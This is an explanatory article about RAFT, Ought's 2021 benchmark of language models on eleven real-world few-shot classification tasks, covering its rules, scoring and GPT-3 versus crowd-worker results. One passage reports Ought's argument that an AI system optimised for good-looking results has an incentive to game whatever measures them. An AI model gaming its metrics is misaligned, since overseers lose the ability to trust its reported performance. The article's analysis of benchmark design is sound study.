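# RAFT: Ought's 2021 benchmark of language models on real-world few-shot classification

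## Why Ought built a benchmark from real classification work

RAFT (Real-world Annotated Few-shot Tasks) is a benchmark of eleven text-classification tasks for language models. Ought, a nonprofit machine-learning lab, released it in September 2021 with Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, and with researchers at several universities and institutes. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models would soon do classification work that had until then gone to human research assistants. They supplied 50 labelled examples per task and compared automatic systems with paid crowd workers, who beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on average. They presented the benchmark in the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference.

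The question mattered in practice because a model that could match people on economically relevant tasks after seeing a few examples could be used for many different jobs, with little labelling for each new one. The evidence in 2021 was mixed. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had shown few-shot learning across a wide range of language tasks, but other researchers had found that performance varied a good deal with the task and the exact set-up.

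### Classifying text from a few examples

Text classification assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Researchers compare systems using a benchmark, which is a shared set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule.

One of RAFT's tasks began at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank in Berlin. Its data science unit wanted to know which countries' organisations had contributed most to semiconductor research over 25 years, and how much of the work came from universities and how much from companies. The unit had a list of institutions, each with the title of a conference paper, and somebody had to go down the list and mark what kind of institution each one was. The written instruction for the task explains where the list comes from and asks for one of three labels: "university", "company" or "research institute". Three of the labelled examples look like this, with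 the paper titles paraphrased:

| Institution | Subject of its paper | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State Univ. | A receiver for communication between chips | university |
| Advanced LCD Technology Development Center | Transistors for displays | company |
| imec | An implantable chip that records heart signals | research institute |

The middle row shows why the task can be difficult. A "development center" could easily be a public laboratory, so a person or a model has to know, find out or guess that this one is a company.

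Few-shot learning means doing a new task after seeing only a few labelled examples. People do it when they take over a job from a colleague who shows them some finished cases. Language models can do it in two main ways.

In-context learning puts the instructions and examples into the model's prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. It works because a model such as GPT-3 predicts what comes next in a text. In an essay that the OECD published, Byun and Stuhlmüller, both of Ought, illustrate this with a short list of definitions, each followed by a colon and the word it defines. When the last definition has no word after it, GPT-3 correctly supplies "Catalyst". Its predecessor, GPT-2, missed the pattern and produced nonsense. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Classification works the same way. The prompt holds the instruction,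 some institutions with their labels and one without, and the model's prediction of the next word serves as its answer.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on the examples, changing its parameters or adding a few new ones. Alex and colleagues describe a variant, pattern-exploiting training, in which the researcher phrases the task as a text with a gap and trains the model to fill it. They report that this method had outperformed GPT-3's in-context learning while using much smaller models, so in 2021 it was an open question whether the largest model would be the best few-shot classifier.

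### Ought and its research assistant

Andreas Stuhlmüller, the last author of the RAFT paper, founded Ought and was its president. In *Training ML systems to answer open-ended questions*, he addressed the problem that developers knew how to train a system only if they had a clear metric or could easily give feedback on its output. Someone deciding whether to have a medical procedure or deploy an AI system has no clear metric and can't easily give feedback on the answer.

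Ought's answer was to supervise the steps of the reasoning. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. The person makes the question precise, searches for candidate papers, checks whether each study is a randomised trial on a similar population with a low risk of bias, discards those that fail and summarises the rest. If people can understand and check each step separately, they have grounds to trust the conclusion without waiting years to see whether it was right. Ought used the term "factored cognition" for breaking a long task into small steps that each make sense alone.

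Ought gave two arguments for working this way. The first was that data on outcomes is expensive or impossible to get for long-range forecasts and policy decisions, so a method that depends on such data will lag on the questions that matter most. The second concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Ought argued that a system that developers optimise only for good-looking results has an incentive to game whatever measures the results, and that a very capable system might do so with catastrophic consequences. Ought conceded that training a whole system end to end can almost always raise its score on any single metric, and that research on vision and language had already moved to end-to-end training, abandoning structured systems that could not keep up.

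That concession helps explain why an organisation worried about alignment was building a product. Few developers will adopt a safer method that performs worse. In a public question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought staff said they hoped their research assistant, Elicit, would show by example that there was a better way to do certain complex tasks, which others would then copy out of self-interest. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) warned that too many crowd-pleasing features would stall the mission, while too much pure research would show at best that the approach was theoretically interesting.

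The staff also had a research reason that bears more directly on benchmarks. In its early experiments on factored cognition, Ought had struggled to choose among possible test tasks, including essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasting questions. When an experiment failed, nobody could tell whether the method or the choice of task was at fault, and the findings seemed unlikely to hold up in real use. With a product to build, the staff could ask which tasks its users needed. They also admitted drawbacks. Sometimes the best fix for a product problem was a bigger model, which taught them nothing about alignment, and even in 2022 they judged language models barely good enough to stand in for crowd workers.

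Elicit had by then changed purpose more than once. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) describes it as a tool for building and sharing predictions. In December 2020, Ought's post *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* announced features that let users define an action by giving GPT-3 a few training examples and then have Elicit apply it to thousands of publications or other items. During 2021 Ought turned Elicit towards literature review, treating classification, search and summarisation as building blocks of research that a language model could carry out. By the spring of 2022, about 1,500 people used Elicit each month.

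In September 2023, the nonprofit Ought announced that it had spun off its product Elicit as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose (Ought, 2023). Ought sold the new company the intellectual property, kept an equity stake and expected its own operations to be minimal for the next few years. Most of Ought's staff moved to Elicit, which reported $9 million in seed funding and more than 200,000 monthly users.

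### How RAFT connects to Elicit

To find datasets, Alex and colleagues put out a general request for collaborators, searched two public collections and approached people who used Ought's product Elicit for classification. They do not say which of the eleven tasks, if any, came from those users. Several tasks clearly came from the coauthors' own work. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, had helped compile a bibliography of AI safety papers. Michael Noetel of the Australian Catholic University had led a review of research on charitable giving. Four other coauthors had taken part in a study of the impact statements that NeurIPS required from authors in 2020.

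The other link is the number of labelled examples. In the authors' experience of running Elicit, users were willing to label about 50 items by hand when they had a few thousand more to get through. The authors give no usage figures, but what actual users will do is still a better basis than most for choosing the number.

Anything beyond those links is inference. Alex and colleagues argue for RAFT entirely on applied grounds, without appealing to alignment or the supervision of reasoning. Ought's *Updates*, a list of the lab's announcements from 2018 to 2023, has no entry for the benchmark. The closest thing to a comment from Ought's side is the OECD essay, where Byun and Stuhlmüller cite RAFT when suggesting that language models will automate simple, intuitive language tasks much as early computers automated rule-based information processing. They also imagine AI assistants taking over work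 that researchers now give to contractors or interns, including labelling text datasets.

RAFT can reasonably be read as a test of one component of a longer workflow. Several steps in the iron-supplement example are small classification problems (is this a randomised trial or not?), and Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022) lists classification among the blocks users would combine into longer workflows. The quality of such a workflow is limited by the quality of its steps. RAFT scores only final labels, even though Ought advocated supervising process. Ought's objection to outcome measures was mainly about long tasks, where the outcome arrives too late or a system can fake it, whereas people can check right away whether a given institution is a company.

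### The case against existing benchmarks

Researchers already had several few-shot benchmarks in 2021, but Alex and colleagues argued that these were designed for other purposes. FewGLUE, a few-shot version of the popular SuperGLUE collection of language-understanding tests, was meant to pinpoint where models fall short. FLEX and CrossFit were for studying transfer, meaning how much training on some tasks helps with others. NaturalInstructions measured how well models follow written directions. A high score on any of these did not show whether the same model could do a job that somebody needed done.

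One problem with existing benchmarks was their choice of tasks. SuperGLUE and FewGLUE consist mainly of short texts, whereas applied work often involves long ones. Models of the time handled long texts poorly because they could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and with in-context learning the examples had to fit within the same limit. CrossFit came closer to everyday material. Some of its 160 tasks had arisen naturally, and it shared a source of hate-speech data with RAFT. But it excluded tasks that required outside sources, specialist knowledge or long documents, all difficulties that RAFT was meant to include.

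They did not follow this perfectly. The compilers of the semiconductor data deleted every institution whose name contained "universit", reasoning that any language model would get those right, so they would not help distinguish between models. That is sensible test design, but it is also a small case of choosing items to suit the test, since the think tank would have needed those rows labelled too.

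The authors also objected to how existing benchmarks ran their evaluations, which they thought could either underestimate or overestimate a model. A benchmark may underestimate a model by forbidding it to look anything up, or by naming the categories 0 and 1 where a person would see "about literature" and "about movies". It may also overestimate a model, a claim for which they relied on *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), by Ethan Perez, Douwe Kiela and Kyunghyun Cho.

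In Alex and colleagues' account of that argument, most other benchmarks had overestimated the best few-shot methods because researchers used additional labelled examples to choose their models and settings. Suppose a researcher puts 20 examples in a prompt, tries a dozen wordings and keeps the one that does best on 500 more labelled texts. The published result counts as learning from 20 examples, although the researcher used 520. A user who has labelled only 20 texts cannot choose a wording this way and will probably get worse results. In a true few-shot setting, any tuning must use only the few examples provided. RAFT adopted this rule. Among the critics, Perez commented on early versions of the RAFT concept and Kiela advised on the project's direction.

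Like RAFT, FLEX withheld extra validation data and kept tasks in which one category greatly outnumbers another. However, none of the four few-shot benchmarks let systems retrieve information from the open web, as a research assistant would. RAFT's authors therefore claimed novelty for the combination, saying that to their knowledge no earlier benchmark covering several tasks had been designed to resemble real use in both its tasks and its evaluation. CrossFit is still more useful for studying transfer between tasks.

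### Why classification

Alex and colleagues divide language work roughly into generation, classification and retrieval. They chose classification because it covers many economically valuable jobs, because it had no real-world benchmark yet, and above all because a computer can score it reliably by checking whether each label matches the correct one. Summaries are harder to score because a good one can take many forms. A program that compares a summary with a reference answer may mark down an accurate paraphrase or accept a fluent but wrong one.

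Ought faced that problem in Elicit at about the same time. According to *The Plan for Elicit*, the lab worked in late 2021 on having GPT-3 read a paper's abstract and answer a researcher's question in one sentence. Given only a few examples, the model often wrote sentences that were irrelevant or hard to follow, and it sometimes made claims that the abstract did not support. Fine-tuning made the answers more relevant but at first increased the fabrication. Further rounds on better data reduced misrepresentations to about 10%, which the team still called unacceptable. Ought relied on contractors to evaluate results like these, which would be slow and expensive for a benchmark open to anyone with a model. Choosing classification avoided that expense but left out the summarising and searching that made up much of what Elicit did.

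## The eleven tasks, the rules and the score

Alex and colleagues looked for classification datasets that met four criteria. They wanted naturally occurring data rather than data created to test or improve language models. The labels had to have intrinsic value, meaning that someone would want research assistants or crowd workers to do the labeling if it were fast and cheap enough. They accepted realistic class distributions, even when one category far outnumbered the others. And because entrants could search the web, they dropped tasks whose answers were too easy to find there.

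The last criterion ruled out LIAR, a dataset of statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has rated for truthfulness. A system could have got every answer right by searching the site for each statement.

The authors concede that judging a task's value is subjective. They tried to approximate the distribution of valuable classification tasks but had no survey of such tasks to check their choices against.

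### The tasks

| Task | What there is to sort | Likely user | Classes | Test texts | Special demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE Corpus V2 | Sentences from medical case reports: about a drug's harmful effect or not | Drug-safety researchers | 2 | 5,000 | Expertise |
| Banking77 | Questions to an online bank, by what the customer wants | Customer service | 77 | 5,000 | None |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | Authors' statements: mention a harmful application or not | Researchers studying the statements | 2 | 150 | Long texts |
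| OneStopEnglish | News articles for English learners, by level | Language teachers | 3 | 516 | Long texts |
| Overruling | Legal sentences: overrule an earlier decision or not | Lawyers | 2 | 2,350 | Expertise |
| Semiconductor org types | Institutions, by type | Think tank | 3 | 449 | None |
| Systematic review inclusion | Papers: pass the first screening or not | Review team | 2 | 2,243 | Long texts |
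| TAI safety research | Papers and posts: about the safety of transformative AI or not | Donors and researchers | 2 | 1,639 | Long texts, expertise |
| Terms of Service | Contract sentences: potentially unfair to consumers or not | Consumer advocates | 2 | 5,000 | Expertise |
| TweetEval Hate | Tweets: hate speech against immigrants or women, or not | Content moderators | 2 | 2,966 | None |
| Twitter complaints | Tweets: complaint or not | Customer service | 2 | 3,399 | None |

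The last column follows the authors' judgement of which tasks need expertise or involve long texts. Those judgements are rough. One of the labelled examples for Overruling contains the words "we now explicitly overrule dupree", which a reader with no legal training could label correctly. The AI safety task is harder without background knowledge. Its instructions define transformative AI as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and they exclude any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concerns about the safety of such AI. A labeller therefore has to guess at the authors' motives, which the instructions describe as subjective.

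According to Ought's *Dataset Card for RAFT*, the compilers of the impact statements, the semiconductor list and the AI safety bibliography had all used Elicit to analyse their data before Ought asked to include it. These three have the best claim to be real-world tasks. The bibliography was meant to help donors assess organisations working on AI safety, and the compilers of the impact statements wanted to know whether the conference's new requirement had worked.

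Ought took the other eight datasets from existing sources, and some of them fit less well with the card's claim that nobody originally assembled RAFT's tasks to test language systems. The hate-speech tweets came from TweetEval, itself a benchmark, which had taken them from a task in SemEval-2019, a competition for language systems. The tweets are real, though, and moderators do have to decide whether such tweets are hate speech.

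### The rules and the reasons for them

Alex and colleagues justify most of the rules by comparing them with deployment, where someone has a few thousand texts to sort and little time to label any by hand.

Every entrant gets the same 50 labelled examples per task, about the number that Elicit users would label. The authors drew them at random because a user can't easily choose a balanced set. The limit is the same however many categories a task has. Banking77 has 77, so at least 27 have no example, as *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021) points out. The true number is probably higher, since a random draw of 50 would miss about 40 categories if all were equally common.

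For a category with no example, a system must rely mostly on the category's name, and some of the names are very similar. The label list on Hugging Face includes both "card_arrival" and "card_delivery_estimate", and both "transfer_timing" and "pending_transfer". A bank would surely do better to write one example for each category, which would take only 27 more examples than RAFT provides.

The systematic-review task has a similar problem with only two categories, since 49 of its 50 examples have the same label. People who screen papers professionally have a way around this, which is to label in rounds. According to *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource*, many screening systems learn from a small labelled set and rank the remaining papers by how likely they are to qualify. The researcher then labels another batch from the ranking, and the cycle repeats. RAFT's single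 random draw is realistic for a researcher who labels only one batch, but less so for one willing to label several.

The ban on extra validation data follows from the argument about true few-shot settings. Entrants can still tune a system on the 50 examples, for instance by cross-validation, repeatedly hiding some of the examples and testing the system on them. But Perez and colleagues found that cross-validation was only slightly better than random selection at choosing prompts and settings, and far worse than selection with additional labelled data. A RAFT entrant therefore faces much the same uncertainty as an ordinary user, who must pick a prompt without knowing whether it is good.

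To make up for the shortage of examples, entrants get written instructions and meaningful category names. The authors took the instructions from the publications behind existing datasets or wrote them with the creators of new ones. The instructions vary greatly in length. The banking task has two sentences, while the terms-of-service task has a guide to eight kinds of clause. That guide can replace some knowledge of European consumer law, for example by explaining that any clause letting a company change the terms on its own counts as potentially unfair. The hate-speech instructions exclude insults to police officers and other targets that a reader might otherwise count.

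Entrants may train on other datasets, search the web and use the test texts without their labels. This matches real use, where a research assistant could look things up and a user already has all the unlabelled texts. The authors would have preferred to allow only information that existed when each dataset needed labelling, but had no feasible way to enforce that.

### Training on the test texts

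Letting a system study the test texts before it is scored seems to give it an unfair advantage, even without the labels. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) tested whether this inflates results, using 25 classification tasks and two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. One copy of each model was trained on the unlabelled test texts, and another on the same number of separate texts from the same source. Both copies were then trained on the same 50 or 100 labelled examples and scored on the same test.

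Training on the separate texts raised average accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Replacing them with the test texts changed accuracy by less than half a point, in either direction. A further experiment, in which a newer model, Mistral 7B, classified texts without labelled examples, also showed no unfair advantage. These results support RAFT's rule, although Dubey did not test pattern-exploiting training, which one RAFT entrant combined with the unlabelled test texts.

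Dubey raises a different concern about comparing models. Training on a benchmark's texts may improve a model only on texts of that kind, so its higher score would be weak evidence of how well it does other work. That hardly matters to a user who only needs to classify one set of texts, but it matters more to someone who uses the leaderboard to judge which model is better in general.

The experiments also exposed a weakness in giving everyone the same 50 examples. Dubey repeated each comparison many times with different random samples. Using only one sample per task, as a benchmark normally would, produced a false significant advantage or disadvantage about half the time. The smallest of these false effects was larger than the average gap between neighbouring entries on RAFT's leaderboard, so a difference of one place may depend on which examples the organisers drew. Dubey recommends that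 few-shot benchmarks provide several independent training sets. Each entry would require more resources, but the results would show how much a user's performance depends on luck.

### Submitting predictions

Entrants upload only their predicted labels. Alex and colleagues chose this to give people as much freedom as possible in setting up their systems, and it meant that nobody had to hand over a model. But the organisers could not check how an entrant had produced the labels.

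According to Ought's *RAFT Submission Template*, entrants could upload as often as they liked, but the leaderboard scored only their latest version each Sunday at 12:00 UTC. Entrants could still use the hidden labels as a validation set by submitting many variants and keeping the best, but weekly scoring made this slower than instant scoring would have.

By mid-2024, users on Hugging Face were asking when the leaderboard would accept new submissions. In June 2026, Ought's page there showed a runtime error for the leaderboard.

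A more serious weakness is that the hidden test labels for nine of the eleven datasets were publicly available elsewhere, as Alex and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The other two datasets, the impact statements and the semiconductor institutions, make up only 599 of the 28,712 test texts. Alex and colleagues reply that finding the labels takes some effort and that they discourage it. That is a reasonable defence against casual cheating, but it doesn't support the claim in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) that RAFT makes it "impossible" to cheat by peeking at the test set.

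An entrant could also benefit from the public labels unintentionally. A system that searches the web for the title of an AI safety paper might find the bibliography that supplied the answer, a less obvious form of the problem that ruled out LIAR. Models trained on web text after 2021 may also have learned some of the labels. This doesn't show that any particular entrant gained from them, but high scores on the nine tasks deserve more caution than the word "hidden" suggests.

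### How the score works

RAFT's scoring starts from two measures, which a program calculates separately for each category. Precision is the share of texts the system put in the category that really belong there. Recall is the share of texts belonging to the category that the system put there. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A system therefore can't earn a high F1 by finding every example of a category but raising many false alarms, or by identifying a few examples correctly and missing the rest. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the categories in a task, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The RAFT score is the plain average of macro F1 over the eleven tasks.

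The systematic-review task shows why macro-averaged F1 is better than accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct. The reviewers wanted peer-reviewed systematic reviews about giving money to charity, and most of the papers they screened did not qualify. One labelled example is about altering the apparent age of faces in images. A system that always answers "not included" scores .493, which implies that the reviewers wanted only about 3% of the papers. Its accuracy would be about 97%, even though it would find none of the papers they wanted.

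Let *p* be the share of test papers labeled "included". Always answering "not included" gives that category a precision of 1 − *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). This answer never finds an included paper, so the F1 for "included" is 0. The average of the two is (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). Setting this equal to the published score of .493 gives a *p* of about .028, or roughly 62 of the 2,243 papers. Because that score is rounded, the true number could be from 58 to 66.

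By the same calculation, the larger category holds about 89% of the terms-of-service sentences and 80% of the medical ones, but only about 51% of those in Overruling.

With 62 included papers, the constant answer can be compared with two invented systems:

| System | Included papers found | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not included" | 0 of 62 | 0 | 97.2% | .493 |
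| Cautious | 31 of 62 | 31 | 97.2% | .743 |
| Thorough | 59 of 62 | 200 | 90.9% | .659 |

Accuracy can't tell the useless system from the cautious one, because each makes 62 mistakes. Macro F1 separates them clearly.

But macro F1 also ranks the cautious system above the thorough one, and a review team would almost certainly prefer the thorough one. It would leave the team 259 papers to read instead of 2,243 and would lose only three that belonged in the review. The cautious system would lose half of the papers that belonged. *A comprehensive systematic review dataset is a rich resource* gives recall above .95 as the level that people in this field consider sufficient for automation, and the thorough system just reaches it. A moderator who removes tweets automatically, however, may worry more about false alarms.

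Alex and colleagues acknowledge that some applications need to minimise false positives and others false negatives, and that an ideal measure of real-world value would take this into account. They list such measures as future work. A single metric makes the leaderboard easy to read, but users can't tell from it which system would serve them best.

Averaging over tasks involves a similar choice. The score weights all eleven tasks equally, so each counts for 9.1%. If the organisers had pooled all the test texts instead, the three tasks with 5,000 texts each would have made up more than half the score, and the impact statements about 0.5%. Equal weighting is sensible, because the size of a test set reflects how much labelled data existed and has little to do with the value of the work. But equal weights don't measure value either, since one impact statement counts about 33 times as much as one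 banking query for reasons unrelated to the value of either label.

A system that always gives the same answer scores .493 on the systematic-review task but almost nothing on Banking77. Averaging can hide such differences between tasks, so a RAFT score of .60 doesn't mean that a system got 60% of the answers right, and two systems with that score may be good at quite different tasks.

### How well the tasks represent real work

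All eleven tasks are in English. The RAFT paper lists this as a limitation and says that covering real-world tasks fully would require more languages, especially for countries with several national languages. Ought's dataset card describes the whole benchmark as American English, which can't be quite right, because the articles for language learners come from *The Guardian*, a British newspaper, and one tweet in the complaints task addresses the British tax office.

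The subjects are also uneven. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations they work with are disproportionately in technology and policy, and that their selection may be biased. Four tasks, which make up 36% of the RAFT score, involve sorting research papers, their authors' statements or the institutions behind them. Two of the four are about AI research itself. The benchmark has nothing like the insurance claims, job applications or warranty returns that companies sort in large numbers. Part of the reason may be that companies can't publish such texts, which is a difficulty for any open benchmark meant to represent commercial work.

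The semiconductor task also differs from real work because its compilers deleted the easy rows containing "universit". This changed the proportions of the three categories, although a realistic class distribution was one of the selection criteria. The filter missed abbreviations such as "North Carolina State Univ." A system's score on this task probably understates how well it would have done on the think tank's full list.

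Some of the official labels are open to dispute. For the impact statements and the semiconductor institutions, Ought paid three contractors to label each item and used the majority label. The documentation warns that what counts as a harmful application is highly subjective and urges caution in using those labels. Riedel says he and his collaborator undoubtedly made mistakes in applying their own criteria to the AI safety bibliography. On such tasks, RAFT counts any answer that differs from the official label as an error, even if another careful reader would agree with it.

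## How GPT-3 and crowd workers scored

Alex and colleagues tested GPT-3 and paid crowd workers on all eleven tasks. The crowd workers' RAFT score was .735 and GPT-3's was .627. Both scores are averages that depend on choices about prompts, samples and instructions.

### How GPT-3 classified a text

GPT-3 classified texts by in-context learning. For each text, a program built a new prompt containing, in order, the task's instructions, a list of the possible labels, some labelled examples and the text to classify. The prompt ended with the word "Label:".

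For each text, the program used ada, a smaller OpenAI model, to choose the most similar of the 50 labelled examples. Ought's *raft baselines* (2021), the code behind the test, puts the most similar example last, right before the text to classify. In one banking prompt, a customer asks "where did my funds come from?" The example just above it, "How can I tell the source for my available funds?", has the label "verify_source_of_funds", so GPT-3 could classify the customer's question correctly by copying that label.

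Everything had to fit into 2,048 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads. If the instructions take up *I* tokens and the separators between examples take up *S*, the number left for texts is:

*E* = 2,048 − *I* − *S*

The text to classify could use up to a quarter of *E*, and the *N* examples shared the rest equally. If the instructions and separators use 250 tokens, *E* is 1,798. The text to classify can then use up to about 449 tokens, and each example gets about 134 if there are ten examples, or about 53 if there are 25. Any tokens the text to classify doesn't need go to the examples, so a 60-token tweet would leave about 173 for each of ten examples.

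When a text was too long, the program cut off its end but kept the label. Alex and colleagues did this because only one or two complete articles for English learners would have fit in the prompt, so GPT-3 had to judge the reading level of a long article from its opening. The program also left out web addresses and authors' names and put the most informative fields first.

To get an answer, the program retrieved GPT-3's 100 most likely next tokens with their probabilities and looked for the first token of each label. Suppose GPT-3 gave "university" a probability of .40, "research" .30 and "company" .10. The program would divide each by their sum, .80, to get .50 for university, .375 for research institute and .125 for company, and would answer "university". Many banking labels start with the same token, such as "card_arrival" and "card_delivery_estimate", so the program put a number in front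 of each banking label.

### Tuning on 50 examples

Alex and colleagues chose the prompt's settings by leave-one-out cross-validation, hiding one of the 50 labelled examples at a time.

The average score was .551 with a prompt that only listed the labels and .593 with task-specific instructions. Choosing similar examples rather than random ones raised it further, to .622. The second gain came entirely from two tasks, the articles for English learners and the AI safety papers, which each improved by more than .2. On the other nine tasks together, random examples did slightly better.

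The RAFT researchers also tried 5, 10, 25 and 49 examples per prompt and picked the best number for each task. Five worked best for four tasks, because longer excerpts from a few examples helped more than short excerpts from many.

Alex and colleagues acknowledge that these choices were unreliable. Perez and colleagues had used cross-validation on five examples to choose prompts for factual questions. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% by chance. RAFT provides 50 examples per task, but its cross-validation estimates could still be far off. On the terms-of-service task, GPT-3 scored .789 in cross-validation with five examples per prompt, but .574 on the test set.

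The test run mistakenly used 50 examples for the hate-speech task, although GPT-3 had scored higher in cross-validation with 25 (.778) than with 49 (.718). Even if the whole difference had carried over to the test, GPT-3's RAFT score would have risen by only about .005.

Running GPT-3 on the test sets cost about $2,600, or nine cents per text. OpenAI subsidised the work with free computing credits.

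### The other automatic baselines

| System | Method | RAFT score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Plurality vote of five people | .735 |
| GPT-3 | In-context learning | .627 |
| AdaBoost | 100 small decision trees using counts of words and phrases | .514 |
| GPT-Neo | In-context learning with a much smaller model | .481 |
| GPT-2 | In-context learning with GPT-3's predecessor | .458 |
| BART | No labelled examples; trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | .382 |
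| Plurality-class baseline | Always the most common class | .331 |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | Instructions and labels but no examples | .292 |

AdaBoost dates from the 1990s, and its only information about language is what it can count in the 50 examples, but it beat GPT-Neo and GPT-2. It did well where a few words are enough to identify the answer, scoring .838 on the legal sentences, and very badly on the banking queries, at .023. The comparison is a little unfair to the two small language models, because Alex and colleagues tuned the numbers of examples for GPT-3 and used the same numbers for them.

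Surprisingly, GPT-3 without examples did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. On two tasks it seems to have put every text in the rarer category, which may explain the result. If that category makes up a share *p* of the texts, a system that always chooses it has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*) for that category and 0 for the other, so its macro F1, the average of the two, is *p*/(1 + *p*). This gives .163 for the medical sentences, where *p* is about .195, and .027 for the systematic-review papers, where *p* is about .028. Both match GPT-3's published scores to three decimals.

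GPT-3 apparently marked nearly every medical sentence as reporting a harmful drug effect, and nearly every paper as belonging in the review. Labelled examples probably helped partly by showing how rare those answers should be.

### How the crowd baseline worked

Alex and colleagues recruited workers through Surge, a crowdsourcing platform. They adapted a procedure from *SuperGLUE* (2019), which first had workers practise on each task and kept those who scored at or above the median.

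RAFT's qualification round used 20 of the 50 labelled examples as a test and showed workers the other 30 for reference. To pass, workers had to label at least ten and reach the median accuracy. Those who passed could see all 50 examples while they labelled 100 randomly drawn test texts. Five people labelled each text, and the most common answer counted, with ties broken at random. Workers could search the web. If the instructions and the examples seemed to conflict, they were to follow the examples.

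The systematic-review task had no qualification round and used a sample of 200 papers instead of 100, which Alex and colleagues attribute to the extreme class imbalance. Because 49 of the 50 examples were labelled "not included", a worker could have passed a qualification test by giving that answer every time.

The workers received $2,030 in total, and Alex and colleagues conservatively estimate that they earned $15 an hour. At that rate, the 6,000 votes took at most about 135 hours, or roughly 80 seconds each, even if none of the money went on the qualification rounds. Workers can sort tweets much faster than that, but the average leaves little time for reading long articles or looking things up.

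Crowd labeling cost about $1.69 for each of the 1,200 texts, nearly 19 times what GPT-3 cost per text. At that rate, labeling the complete test sets would have cost almost $49,000.

### Where the crowd was ahead

| Task | Crowd | GPT-3 | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | .607 | .299 | .308 |
| OneStopEnglish | .646 | .431 | .215 |
| TweetEval Hate | .722 | .526 | .196 |
| NeurIPS impact statement risks | .857 | .679 | .178 |
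| ADE Corpus V2 | .830 | .686 | .144 |
| Semiconductor org types | .908 | .769 | .139 |
| Twitter complaints | .897 | .821 | .076 |
| Terms of Service | .627 | .574 | .053 |
| Overruling | .917 | .937 | −.020 |
| TAI safety research | .609 | .656 | −.047 |
| Systematic review inclusion | .468 | .516 | −.048 |

Crowd workers outscored GPT-3 on eight of the eleven tasks, and their average lead across all eleven was .11. Banking77 accounts for about a quarter of that lead. Their average lead on the other ten tasks was .09.

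Banking77 was hard for GPT-3 because the list of 77 labels took up much of the prompt and many labels had no example. A person can read the list and work out what "card_swallowed" means. Still, the crowd's score is difficult to interpret. If all the labels were equally common, a random sample of 100 queries would miss about 21 of the 77. Ought's tuning code gives a missing label a score of zero. If Alex and colleagues scored the crowd the same way, even perfect workers could have reached only about .73, and the true gap between the crowd and GPT-3 would be larger than the table shows.

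GPT-3 also did poorly on two of the tasks with long texts, the articles for English learners and the impact statements. Alex and colleagues suggest that the 2,048-token limit may have contributed, which seems likely given how much text the program had to cut.

Some of the workers' .196 lead on the hate-speech task may reflect better instructions. Alex and colleagues say they gave the crowd the same instructions that they provide for use with language models, but they shortened the longer ones for GPT-3 to save space. For hate speech, GPT-3 got a general definition, while the workers also got detailed guidelines on what counts and what doesn't. But GPT-3 beat them on the AI safety papers, even though it got little more than the headings of the five criteria that the workers could read in full.

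### How precise the crowd's scores are

The differences on several tasks are too small to mean much. Overruling has two categories of nearly equal size, so macro F1 is close to accuracy, and GPT-3's lead of .020 corresponds to two of the crowd's 100 sentences. Another random sample could easily have reversed the result, and the same is true for the terms-of-service clauses and the AI safety papers. The average over eleven tasks is much steadier because errors in the separate samples partly cancel out, so the crowd's average lead of .11 is probably too large to be chance.

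The systematic-review score is the least reliable of all. Only about 3% of the papers qualified, so a sample of 200 would contain five or six. The crowd's .468 is below the .493 that a system gets by always answering "not included", which makes the workers look worse than useless. But very different results can produce that score. Suppose the sample held six papers that qualified:

| Qualifying papers found | False alarms | Macro F1 |
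|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 18 | .468 |
| 1 of 6 | 18 | .509 |
| 3 of 6 | 52 | .468 |

Workers who found half of the papers would have been of some use to a review team, unlike those who found none. Finding one more paper, as in the second row, would have put the crowd above the plurality-class baseline and almost level with GPT-3. This task therefore gives very little evidence about whether people or GPT-3 were better at screening papers.

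### What kind of human performance it measures

RAFT's question was about research assistants, and the crowd baseline has both advantages and disadvantages compared with one. A vote among five screened workers will usually be more accurate than one of those workers alone. But an assistant who spends weeks on a project learns what the researcher wants and can ask about difficult cases, while the crowd workers had written instructions, 50 examples and perhaps a minute for each text.

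The official labels for the impact statements and the semiconductor institutions also came from paid contractors, so the crowd's high scores on those tasks, .857 and .908, partly measure how well two groups of paid labellers agree. People may share a way of reading the instructions that GPT-3 lacks, which would raise the crowd's scores even where the contractors were wrong.

Alex and colleagues conclude that the crowd struggled on tasks that required specialist knowledge. Of the four tasks they had put in that group, the crowd clearly beat GPT-3 only on the medical sentences. It led narrowly on the terms of service and lost on the legal sentences and the AI safety papers. Its average lead was .03 on these four tasks and .15 on the other seven.

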